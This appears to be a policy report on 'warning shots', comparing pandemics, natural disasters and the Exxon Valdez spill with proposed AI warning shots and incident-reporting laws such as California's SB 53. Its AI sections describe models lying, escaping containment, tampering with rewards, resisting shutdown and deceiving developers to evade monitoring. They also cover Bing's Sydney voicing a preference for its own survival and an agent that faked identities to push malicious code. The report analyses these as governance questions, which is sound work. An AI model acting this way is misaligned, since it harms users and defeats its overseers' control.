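# Warning shots in technology governance: what counts as one, and whether pandemic near misses have moved policy

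## What is a warning shot, and how can we tell whether one changed policy?

In the study of large-scale risks, a warning shot is an event that gives evidence of a much larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. The SARS outbreak of 2003 is a standard example. A new respiratory virus spread between continents through air travel, killed several hundred people and disappeared after some months of quarantine and contact tracing. It gave a fair idea of what a more persistent virus might do. The phrase is now common in debates about artificial intelligence, where many people expect governments to take the gravest risks seriously only after a frightening but limited accident. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends partly on how governments responded to earlier warnings. Infectious disease has provided many recent ones: SARS, Ebola, COVID-19 and a number of laboratory accidents.

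### From signal to evidence

The phrase comes from gunnery. The U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard* requires a commander to "fire a gun as a warning signal" before firing at a ship that refuses to stop, unless the warning would unreasonably endanger people or property nearby. In policing, the *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017), from eleven American police organisations, defines a warning shot as one that an officer fires to make someone comply, without meaning to injure them. It permits warning shots only where deadly force would already be justified, and only if the shot has a defined target, creates no substantial risk of hurting anyone and seems likely to make deadly force unnecessary.

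A warning shot, whether fired at sea or on the street, is a message to a particular recipient. Both sides understand it to mean "stop, or the next shot will hit." The person who fires it decides whether to fire again, and takes care that the warning does no damage.

Almost none of this applies to an accident. Nobody sends an accident as a warning, so the people who have to act must work out for themselves what it is evidence of, how large the underlying danger is and whether anything will follow. Nobody limits the harm either, so the "warning" may itself kill thousands.

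The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in a 1970 book. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which an actor can send with little effort or sacrifice to announce its intentions, from indices, which are evidence of how the actor will probably behave and which either require sacrifice or are integral to what the actor is. An accident is closer to an index, though Jervis was writing about the conduct of states, not about reactors or viruses. In one respect an accident is better evidence than a signal, because nobody composed it to impress an audience. But it has to be interpreted, and the people interpreting it have interests. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he marked as work in progress, Birkland (2019) argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, to which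 each side in a policy debate attaches whatever meaning suits its goals. Opponents of nuclear power could take the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979 as evidence that reactors melt, while supporters could take it as evidence that containment buildings hold. A regulator can therefore find reassurance in an accident, which a captain could hardly find in a shell landing ahead of his ship.

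### Disasters, near misses and focusing events

Several neighbouring terms overlap with "warning shot", and the overlaps cause confusion because the terms describe different properties of an event.

A warning shot is an event that provides evidence of a larger danger, and the term makes sense only when one can name that danger. The event may itself be a disaster, which does great harm, or a near miss, which could have done great harm but did not, because of luck or defence. It counts as a warning shot even if nobody heeds it. If the term covered only events that people heeded, the question of whether warning shots change policy would be settled by definition.

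The term "focusing event" describes an event's effect on attention. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined it in 1984 and used it loosely for crises, symbols that catch on, and even policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, describes his version as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or suggests future harm, to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. In what follows, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and rare event that the public and policymakers learn of together and that puts a problem on the agenda.

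| Event | Harm | Focusing event? | Larger danger it gave evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Near miss: a partial meltdown with very little release of radiation | Yes, above all in the United States | A reactor accident with a large release |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Disaster | Yes outside the Soviet Union, where governments and publics learned of it together | More such accidents at other reactors, with fallout across borders |
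| SARS, 2002–04 | Disaster where it struck, near miss for the world | Yes, on the whole | A pandemic of a virus that is harder to contain |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | Disaster | Disputed | A deadlier pandemic, natural or engineered |

SARS fits two categories, depending on whose harm one counts. It made more than 8,000 people ill and killed more than 770, so it was a disaster for the hospitals and cities affected and a near miss for everyone else. DeLeo and colleagues grouped it with hurricanes and terrorist attacks, as an event that drew a sudden spike of attention that soon passed. They also counted how often novel diseases were mentioned in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Apart from COVID-19, SARS was the only outbreak with a statistically detectable effect on both, although the effect on Congress was significant only at a lenient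 threshold. They would expect little learning from an event that leaves the agenda so fast, but they did not test that.

COVID-19 is harder to classify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it does not meet most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Chinese officials reported a cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, and the first American case followed three weeks later. Heavy news coverage in the United States began only in February and March, when health officials had already been at work for weeks. The harm was also global rather than confined to a particular place or community. However, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a more recent article, treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event on a global scale. The disagreement is mostly about the term. Neither side disputes that COVID-19 took over the agenda, and DeLeo and colleagues found that it did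 so far more than any earlier outbreak in their data. They question whether that attention led to learning.

### What COVID-19 was a warning of

If COVID-19 was a warning shot, it was a warning about something worse, because a warning has to come while the disaster can still be prevented. By the time most governments understood COVID-19, it was too late to prevent it, and reported deaths eventually passed seven million.

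SARS killed about one in ten of the people known to have caught it. COVID-19 had killed about one in fifty by early 2021, based on the totals that DeLeo and colleagues give (107 million cases and 2.3 million deaths). Both ratios overstate the true risk, since mild cases often go uncounted, but the gap between them is real. A virus that spread as widely as COVID-19 and was as lethal as SARS would be far worse than either. COVID-19 gave good evidence that a new respiratory virus can get past the defences of rich and poor countries alike. It is less direct evidence about an engineered pandemic, because it showed how exposed societies are to that kind of pathogen but very little about how likely anyone is to make one.

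This distinction affects which laws count as a response to a warning. Between March and August 2020 the US Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, among them an $8.3 billion public health measure and a $2 trillion relief programme. According to DeLeo and colleagues, these laws paid for tests, care and economic support, but none was meant to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. On that account, they were a response to the disaster, since a response to the warning would have to prepare for the next pandemic. In 2021 the same researchers thought Congress would probably take up such reforms once the emergency receded.

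### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used explanation of why some events lead to laws and others only to headlines is Kingdon's, which he built from interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy in Washington. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces this explanation and four decades of amendments to it.

Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that policymakers have come to think government should address, because of a worsening statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a crisis. The solution stream (Kingdon called it the policy stream) contains proposals that experts, officials and lobbyists have worked out, often long before anyone wanted them. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, pressure groups and the public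 mood. Occasionally a problem has policymakers' attention when a workable solution is available and the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have a proposal ready and wait for a window.

In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that many Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, so the solutions already existed. The spill drew attention to the problem, the television pictures changed the politics, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had the same effect twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have shown it live.

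However, an event alone does not open a policy window. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that organised groups often try to widen or contain the issue afterwards. According to Signé, this research indicates that the outcome depends on how much interest the field already attracted, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether any group is ready to mobilise. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Delay also helps those who oppose change, because the window closes as alarm fades and the costs of acting become visible.

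Signé also describes a later refinement by the political scientist Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who divide the window into an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, when supporters must assemble the votes and get past the vetoes. A measure that survives both can still fail during implementation. A warning that everyone has heard can therefore fail to change policy at any of these stages.

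### Four tests of lasting change

For that reason, "did policy change?" is too blunt a question. Later sections apply four questions to each case. These questions were written for this report and are not an established scale, though they follow the stages that policy scholars distinguish.

1. Did a government or an international body officially recognise the danger? Condolences and a promise of "never again" do not count. An inquiry, a strategy or a resolution has to name the larger danger and not merely the event.
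2. Did anyone adopt a law, set up a body or vote a budget because of it?
3. Did that law, body or budget still exist, and still have money, years later, when attention had moved elsewhere?
4. Did it work when somebody next needed it?

Many accounts of a crisis stop at the second question because a new law is easy to find and date. DeLeo and colleagues caution that passing a law after an event does not prove that policymakers learned from it, because many such laws only send more money through existing programmes. The third question covers cases where a later government abolishes the agency or nobody replenishes the stockpile. We cannot yet answer it for very recent events.

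The fourth question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because we can't judge a plan until an emergency tests it, and that emergency may be slightly different from the one the planners had in mind. The Oil Pollution Act does well on the first three questions, since Congress named the danger and legislated, and the law is still in force. But the double hulls it required on tankers didn't help in 2010, because the next major American spill came from the *Deepwater Horizon* well in the Gulf of Mexico.

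Even if a case passes all four tests, the policy change might have happened anyway. Birkland, who has spent much of his career studying focusing events, now writes that they can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies on their own. We can't observe 1989 without the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so the evidence has to be indirect. It helps to know whether the proposal existed before the event, whether it was stuck or already moving, and whether comparable countries that escaped the event adopted the same policy at about the same time. There is a good case that the spill led to the 1990 law, because a long deadlock ended within about a year and a half of it. If a reform was already advancing, its passage is weaker evidence of the event's influence, even if its sponsors often mention the disaster.

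### WHO and the International Health Regulations

The same difficulty arises with the main international rules on outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them. WHO can advise, coordinate and publish, but it cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them or punish a government that hides an outbreak.

WHO's chief legal instrument is the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states detect outbreaks and report them to WHO. A state that judges an event on its territory to be a possible international emergency must report it within 24 hours. WHO's Director-General, after consulting a committee of outside experts, can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This formal alarm allows the Director-General to issue temporary, non-binding recommendations to governments, for instance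 on travel. The Director-General declared such an emergency for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. People remember much better that WHO called COVID-19 a "pandemic" that March, but the word had no legal effect under the Regulations as they then stood.

The International Health Regulations took their modern form in 2005, two years after SARS, but SARS did not start the reform. WHO's member states had asked for a revision in 1995. SARS still seems to have mattered, by speeding up the reform and perhaps making it stronger.

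## What counts as a warning shot in AI?

People who worry about AI use "warning shot" to mean several things, including a change in expert opinion, a symptom of a technical fault, and an accident of a certain size. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open questions what might serve as a warning shot and which kinds would matter to which decision makers. The prediction that we will get a warning shot before anything terrible happens may be a safe bet under one definition and a poor one under another.

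### Definitions by effect

One proposal in a 2020 online debate about AI safety defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial share of the people who matter, such as officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or something comparably final). "Substantial" was soon defined to mean that the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had previously doubted or dismissed the risk.

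One proposal gave the example of an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea. It described such an event as unlikely because most systems would be either too weak to frighten anyone or strong enough to succeed. A system in the narrow range between would probably realise it was not yet strong enough and wait.

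Another participant objected that the definition was too strict. COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics, because it would not persuade half of the people who doubt that a pandemic could threaten humanity's existence. Perhaps no event would ever meet it for any existential risk. Somebody suggested that an asteroid that had to be pushed off course might, but then doubted even that. The reply was that it was too early to say, and that if COVID-19 killed millions, most people would come to support more spending on pandemic preparedness. COVID-19 did kill millions, but a person can support more spending without believing that a pandemic could threaten humanity's existence, which is the belief the definition requires.

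The two sides then found that much of their disagreement was about what share of sceptics an event had to persuade. If a tenth is enough, much smaller failures qualify. The objector expected many of these, such as AI employees embezzling money, assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. The defender of the original definition also conceded that it was unfair to insist on a single event, because a series of minor ones could persuade as many people and was more likely to happen.

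A looser definition, from a comparison of historical crises, covers any event that draws the attention of policymakers and the public to extreme future risks. Chernobyl qualifies because of the harm it did. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 qualifies although it was only a measurement, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 arguably qualifies as a demonstration of capability. This breadth is useful to historians who want many cases to compare. The definition still depends on an event's effect, but on attention rather than belief, which makes it close to the idea of a focusing event.

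Neither version of the definition requires the event to be evidence of anything. ChatGPT showed millions of people that a computer could write fluent prose, but it takes a further argument to conclude that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the 2020 debate, someone proposed that a very well-written book might count as a warning shot. Taken literally, the definition might include such a book if enough sceptics read it, even though nothing dangerous had happened.

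### Definitions by cause and by scale

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for cases where people observe and correct "misaligned power-seeking" in comparatively weak AI systems. Misaligned power-seeking is when a system tries to gain or keep resources and influence in ways its designers did not intend. If this is a real problem, people will probably see and correct it first in weaker systems, which are easier to stop. Weaker systems are also worse at foreseeing that they will get caught, so they are more likely to misbehave where people can see it. Carlsmith's examples include systems that lie to humans, break out of a contained environment, get unauthorised access to resources or tamper with the signal that rewards them during training.

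On this definition a warning shot need not hurt anyone or reach the news. Researchers can even provoke one deliberately in an environment they are confident they can control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the difficulty of staging a scenario that will convince the people who matter.

The system also has to be capable enough to be "strategically aware", meaning that it can make plans that take account of its own position in the world. Carlsmith does not think that false information from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a warning shot. The worrying behaviour is acting well under testing while planning to act differently afterwards, which a system can do only if it can tell testing from real use.

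The great advantage of Carlsmith's definition is that people can apply it without waiting to see how anyone reacts. He doesn't assume that people will react well, and he gives several reasons to doubt that warnings will be enough. But his definition is narrow, because it covers only evidence of misaligned power-seeking. If a terrorist used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pathogen and the police caught him in time, that would be strong evidence of a much larger danger from AI, but it wouldn't count. Investigators also have to establish why a system acted as it did before they can tell whether an event qualifies.

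Other writers define a warning shot by the size of the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes the commonly predicted warning shot as "a limited, sub-existential disaster", a Chernobyl for AI. This definition is probably the closest to everyday usage. It includes any such disaster involving AI, whatever the cause, but excludes near misses because no disaster happened.

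### The Bing chatbot

An episode from 2023 shows how much people can disagree about what counts as a warning shot, even when they can all read the transcripts. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February and opened it to a group of early testers. Within days, they were posting strange conversations. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes how the chatbot told one user that he was not happily married and could not be in love, "because you're not with me". With another user, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and that his phone must be faulty, and told him, "You have not been a good user." Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* reports that Marvin von Hagen, an engineering student, published a reply in which the chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival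 over his.

On 17 February (the date given in Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*), Microsoft limited each Bing chat conversation to five exchanges and each user to fifty a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model", and that the great majority of users found their answer within five exchanges. The company later raised the conversation limit to six exchanges and then to eight, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

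A user had reported the behaviour before the launch. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists a forum post of 23 November 2022, eleven weeks earlier, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. He had been talking to an unannounced preview of Bing, whose persona became widely known as Sydney.

Commentators disagreed about whether Bing Chat's behavior was a warning shot. One online post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, raised the "scary hypothesis" that such failures might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. Another post stated its view in its title, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. A more cautious essay, *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, answered "yes and no". Its best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training and had not developed its own goals, although acting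 out a story could also be dangerous. Microsoft treated the behavior as confusion in long conversations and shortened them. If the cautious essay's guess is right, the episode does not meet Carlsmith's definition, because a system acting out a story is not necessarily seeking power.

About a year and a half later, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used the episode to attack the concept of a warning shot. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern reasons that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, since otherwise we would call it a disaster, so a sceptic can always describe the event as a minor bug, now fixed. Gwern adds that a weak system's early attempts at deception or threats will look amateurish or even adorable, like a small child's cold threat to kill someone. People did laugh at Sydney, made memes about it and set its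 outbursts to music, and after a while they came to see such behaviour as normal for chatbots.

Gwern compares this to what happens before many industrial accidents. Something goes wrong, no harm follows, and the people in charge have every incentive to conclude that the danger was overblown. They carry on until several such faults coincide and cause an accident. Afterwards, investigators find "warning shots" everywhere. Gwern therefore distrusts anyone who promises to take AI deception seriously after a warning shot. He calls the promise "viciously circular" because it amounts to saying that one will believe in a risk when an event makes one believe in it.

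Much of this criticism is right, as the opposite lessons people drew from Three Mile Island show. But the charge of circularity applies only to people who define a warning shot by its effect or never specify what would persuade them. People can avoid circularity by naming the observation in advance. "I will worry if a model breaks out of its test environment without instructions to do so" may be too strict or too lax a standard, but it is not circular. An event can also be evidence before anyone draws a conclusion from it, just as smoke is evidence of a fire even if nobody sees it.

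Gwern's requirement that nothing bad happened is also too strict, since it would exclude SARS. One reader objected to it in a discussion of Gwern's argument, saying he had always taken the term to mean a real disaster, on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, that warns of an existential one. But he partly conceded Gwern's larger point. If hackers released an AI system that did a trillion dollars of damage, he thought, people might well treat it as terrorism or a cybersecurity problem and learn nothing about AI.

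Defining a warning shot by what it is evidence of also has a drawback, because only people who believe the larger danger is real can apply the term. Someone who thinks AI systems could never escape human control will call Sydney a false alarm, and no definition can settle that disagreement.

### What officials count as an incident

Governments define "incidents" in law, usually to decide what companies must report, but rarely use the term "warning shot". It matters whether these definitions cover near misses, because a near miss provides a warning without anyone dying.

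In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguished between AI incidents and AI hazards. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, the disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are therefore hazards. These definitions help governments collect comparable statistics, but do not oblige any company to report.

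California does oblige companies, under a law known as SB 53. As enacted in September 2025, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

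1. someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

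Only the last of these can be a near miss, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. If a model broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not cause injury or damage on that scale, the incident would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its own developer.

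The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary. There are good reasons to keep the reports confidential, since companies report more freely in confidence and some details would help attackers. However, a near miss that reaches the public a year later as a line in a summary is very unlikely to become a focusing event.

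New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events such as the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting "serious incidents". The EU's AI Act defines these as events that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss does not qualify.

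A bill that two American senators introduced in September 2025 is at the other extreme. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Most of the listed behaviours count even if they cause no harm. Read literally, the definition would cover any chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short.

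### Five levels of severity

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They borrow from military alert levels, Britain's terrorism threat levels and an American scale for cyber incidents. Analysts first look for seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, scheming, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They then assign a level, starting from zero, which means that nobody has observed any of the seven.

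- **Level 1:** the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators occur together in the same system.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, systems conceal what they are doing, and there is measurable harm.
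- **Level 5:** the means of control have fundamentally failed, and the harm is large.

The scale's criteria do not include harm until Level 4, so the levels below it can include near misses. The Institute for Security and Technology presented the scale in *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), where the interviewer introduced it as a way to track warning shots. Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

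The scale is hard to apply. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated several recent incidents at Level 2, including the breach of Hugging Face. The think tank was most worried by a case from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent invented online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The think tank identified three indicators in that case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition. Its published criteria suggest Level 3 for two indicators together and Level 4 for three. Perhaps it gave more weight to the absence of harm and the test setting, which would be reasonable, but the scale does not specify how to weigh the criteria against each other, or whether a level describes a single incident or the general state of the world.

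*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has started.

### One blackout, many verdicts

Suppose an AI system shuts down the power grids of several countries. Engineers need a week to contain it and restore power, and some people die in the meantime. The table applies each definition to this event and to a version in which the engineers stop the system minutes before the grids shut down.

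| Definition | The week-long blackout | The same system, stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the minds of most sceptics | Nobody can tell until opinion has shifted or failed to | Only if the news persuades most of them |
| Makes extreme risk salient | Almost certainly a warning shot | Only if the public and policymakers hear of it and take it seriously |
| Carlsmith: weak systems seek power | Yes, if the system was seeking power; no, if it obeyed hackers | The same, since harm is irrelevant |
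| Limited disaster | Yes, whatever the cause | No |
| Gwern: nothing bad happened | No, it is a disaster | Possibly, but people will disagree about what it showed |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard |
| California's SB 53 | Reportable if the developer lost control of the model | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |
| EU code of practice | Reportable because of the deaths | Not reportable |
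| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 4 or 5 | Probably Level 2 or 3 |

Gwern's usage and the disaster definition give opposite answers in both columns. The biggest legal difference depends on whether people or the model directed the attack. California's law covers cyberattacks only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so if criminals had directed the attack themselves, using a model they had paid for, the blackout would fall outside all four of the law's categories, however many people died. It would not count as a warning shot for Carlsmith either. Under the EU's wording, a grid that works again after a week has not suffered an "irreversible" disruption, so the event is reportable because of the deaths.

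The event is hard to place on the five-level scale. It meets one criterion for Level 5, because an AI system pursued its own ends and set off cascading failures in critical infrastructure. But another Level 5 criterion is that corrective measures are ineffective, and the engineers' measures worked after a week. The event is easier to place on Stix and colleagues' two axes, as severe but not very persistent.

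The first row of the table has a deeper problem. The same blackout could have two different aftermaths. In one, investigators publish the system's logs within days, the cause is plain, and most of the officials who used to dismiss the danger change their minds. In the other, the operator blames a faulty update, two governments accuse each other of sabotage, and hardly anyone changes their mind. The system behaved the same way and was equally dangerous in both cases, but if a warning shot is an event that changes the minds of most sceptics, only the first case counts as one.

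On that definition, warning shots always change minds, because the second world's blackout doesn't count as one. They may not always change policy, since officials who have changed their minds may still fail to pass a law. But anyone who plans to wait for a warning shot before acting needs to know how often events like the blackout persuade people, which requires counting the second world too.

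## Do disasters and near misses usually change policy?

Researchers who count all the disasters in a period, not only the famous ones, find little sign that disasters change policy on average. Many people assume the opposite because they can easily name an earthquake or a flood that led to a law. Most of the evidence is about natural hazards, which are common enough to count. There is less evidence on near misses, and most of it is about individuals' choices.

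### A count across 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test of whether disasters change policy. It uses governments' reports on their own progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan they adopted in 2005 to reduce the damage from natural hazards. From 2007 to 2015, governments scored themselves in two-year cycles on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The paper measures policy change by subtracting each country's average score for 2007–11 from its average for 2011–15.

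They compared this with the epidemics, floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards that struck each country in 2007–11, using four measures: the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Because a flood that is routine in one country would be a national disaster in another, they divided each figure by the country's own long-term average. A result above 1 meant that 2007–11 was worse than average for that country.

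About three quarters of the 85 countries reported some improvement in policy, but it had almost nothing to do with how often or how badly hazards had struck them. If disasters drove reform, countries with unusually bad years would have improved more than the others. The researchers fitted trend lines for policy change against each measure of hazard, using baselines of ten to forty years. The average slope was slightly negative (−0.08), and only six of the slopes were statistically significant. Allowing for income, starting scores and type of hazard made no difference. Preparedness in the narrow sense was a partial exception, improving somewhat more after costlier disasters, but that result depended on the baseline.

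The averages hide large differences between countries. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its thirty-year average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which also caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Japan reported no change in policy. Chile's losses were about five and a half times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt suggests that part of the explanation is the political crisis after the emergency, when people start to question the decision makers and their preparations.

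The study has important limits. Governments scored themselves, and the researchers checked the scores against published research only for the two countries that reported the most improvement. The scores describe policies and don't measure whether anyone became safer. They also exclude regional projects, such as the tsunami warning system that countries around the Indian Ocean built after 2004. A law that took ten years to pass would fall outside the study period.

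I think a more important limit for warning shots is that the sample included few enormous shocks. A high score need not mean a national catastrophe. Australia scored 2.94 for deaths, nearly three times its long-term average, based on 21 deaths. The study is therefore good evidence that a few bad years do not normally lead to reform, but much weaker evidence about a single enormous shock.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes and the people with a plan

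Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and concluded that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock, while Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results.

Earthquakes and hurricanes both recur and do great damage, but earthquakes seem to have influenced American policy more often. In his lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed a long series of American laws and programmes that followed earthquakes. He could think of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy.

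| Event | Some of what followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach earthquake, 1933 | California required safer school buildings |
| San Fernando earthquake, 1971 | California laws on building near faults, hospital safety and a seismic safety commission |
| Mexico City earthquake, 1985 | Two Californian earthquake laws in 1986 |
| Loma Prieta earthquake, 1989 | California borrowed money to strengthen public buildings |
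| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Florida changed its building code and its enforcement, and set up a catastrophe fund |

The Mexico City row is encouraging, because it suggests that a state can learn from somebody else's disaster.

Birkland attributes this mainly to experts. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were playing down the danger. Structural engineers organised themselves in the following decades. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, these groups came up with the first ideas for a national policy, and they kept it under discussion until Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. By then they had allies in government, including Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. In terms of Kingdon's streams, the experts had a solution ready before the next problem arose.

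Hurricanes had a much smaller professional lobby, and Congress did not create a comparable wind programme until 2004. Birkland gives other reasons for the difference. Forecasters can warn people of a hurricane, so people evacuate and come to regard storms as a part of life, whereas earthquakes are more frightening because nobody can predict them. Hurricanes also strike scattered places, while California has repeated earthquakes. Engineers can make a building resist shaking, but the best protection against hurricanes often involves restricting where people build.

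The difference showed in congressional hearings. When witnesses at earthquake hearings were not discussing a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing the hazard. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. A hurricane could therefore get plenty of attention in Congress without anyone using it to promote a plan for the next one.

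Birkland describes natural hazards as "policy without publics", a term from the political scientist Peter May, because no mass movement campaigns for stricter building codes, which leaves specialists to press for them. Nohrstedt and colleagues found that the type of hazard made no difference across their 85 countries. This seems to contradict Birkland, but his explanation depends less on the hazard than on who had organised around it, and there is no reason to expect seismologists to be equally influential everywhere.

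Even the successes look weaker when judged by what happened later. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland describes a 1988 federal law that funded mitigation, or work to reduce damage from future disasters. Until mid-1996, the programme's spending was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, and communities could get the money only after suffering a disaster. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare in advance. The Bush administration ended it in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, one of the places where it had been most active. Members of Congress tried and failed to restore its funding. Birkland concluded that officials had written mitigation into law without changing their behaviour.

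### Why a rational politician underspends

Perhaps officials neglect preparedness because voters give them no reason to do otherwise. The economist Andrew Healy and the political economist Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They matched county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's permanent loyalty to one party could not produce the result.

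Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

It did have an effect on damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That sounds trivial, but the damage was far larger than the spending:

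- damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it was about $49.4 million;
- preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million;
- dividing the first amount by the second gives about $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar, in a single cycle.

Levees and stronger buildings last longer than one election cycle. After allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $15 in total.

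The exact figure is uncertain. The standard error in their regression implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle estimate. Their estimate is also an average over projects already built, and the next project will probably be less valuable. Birkland cites a 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council that put the benefit at $4 per dollar, which would still be an excellent return.

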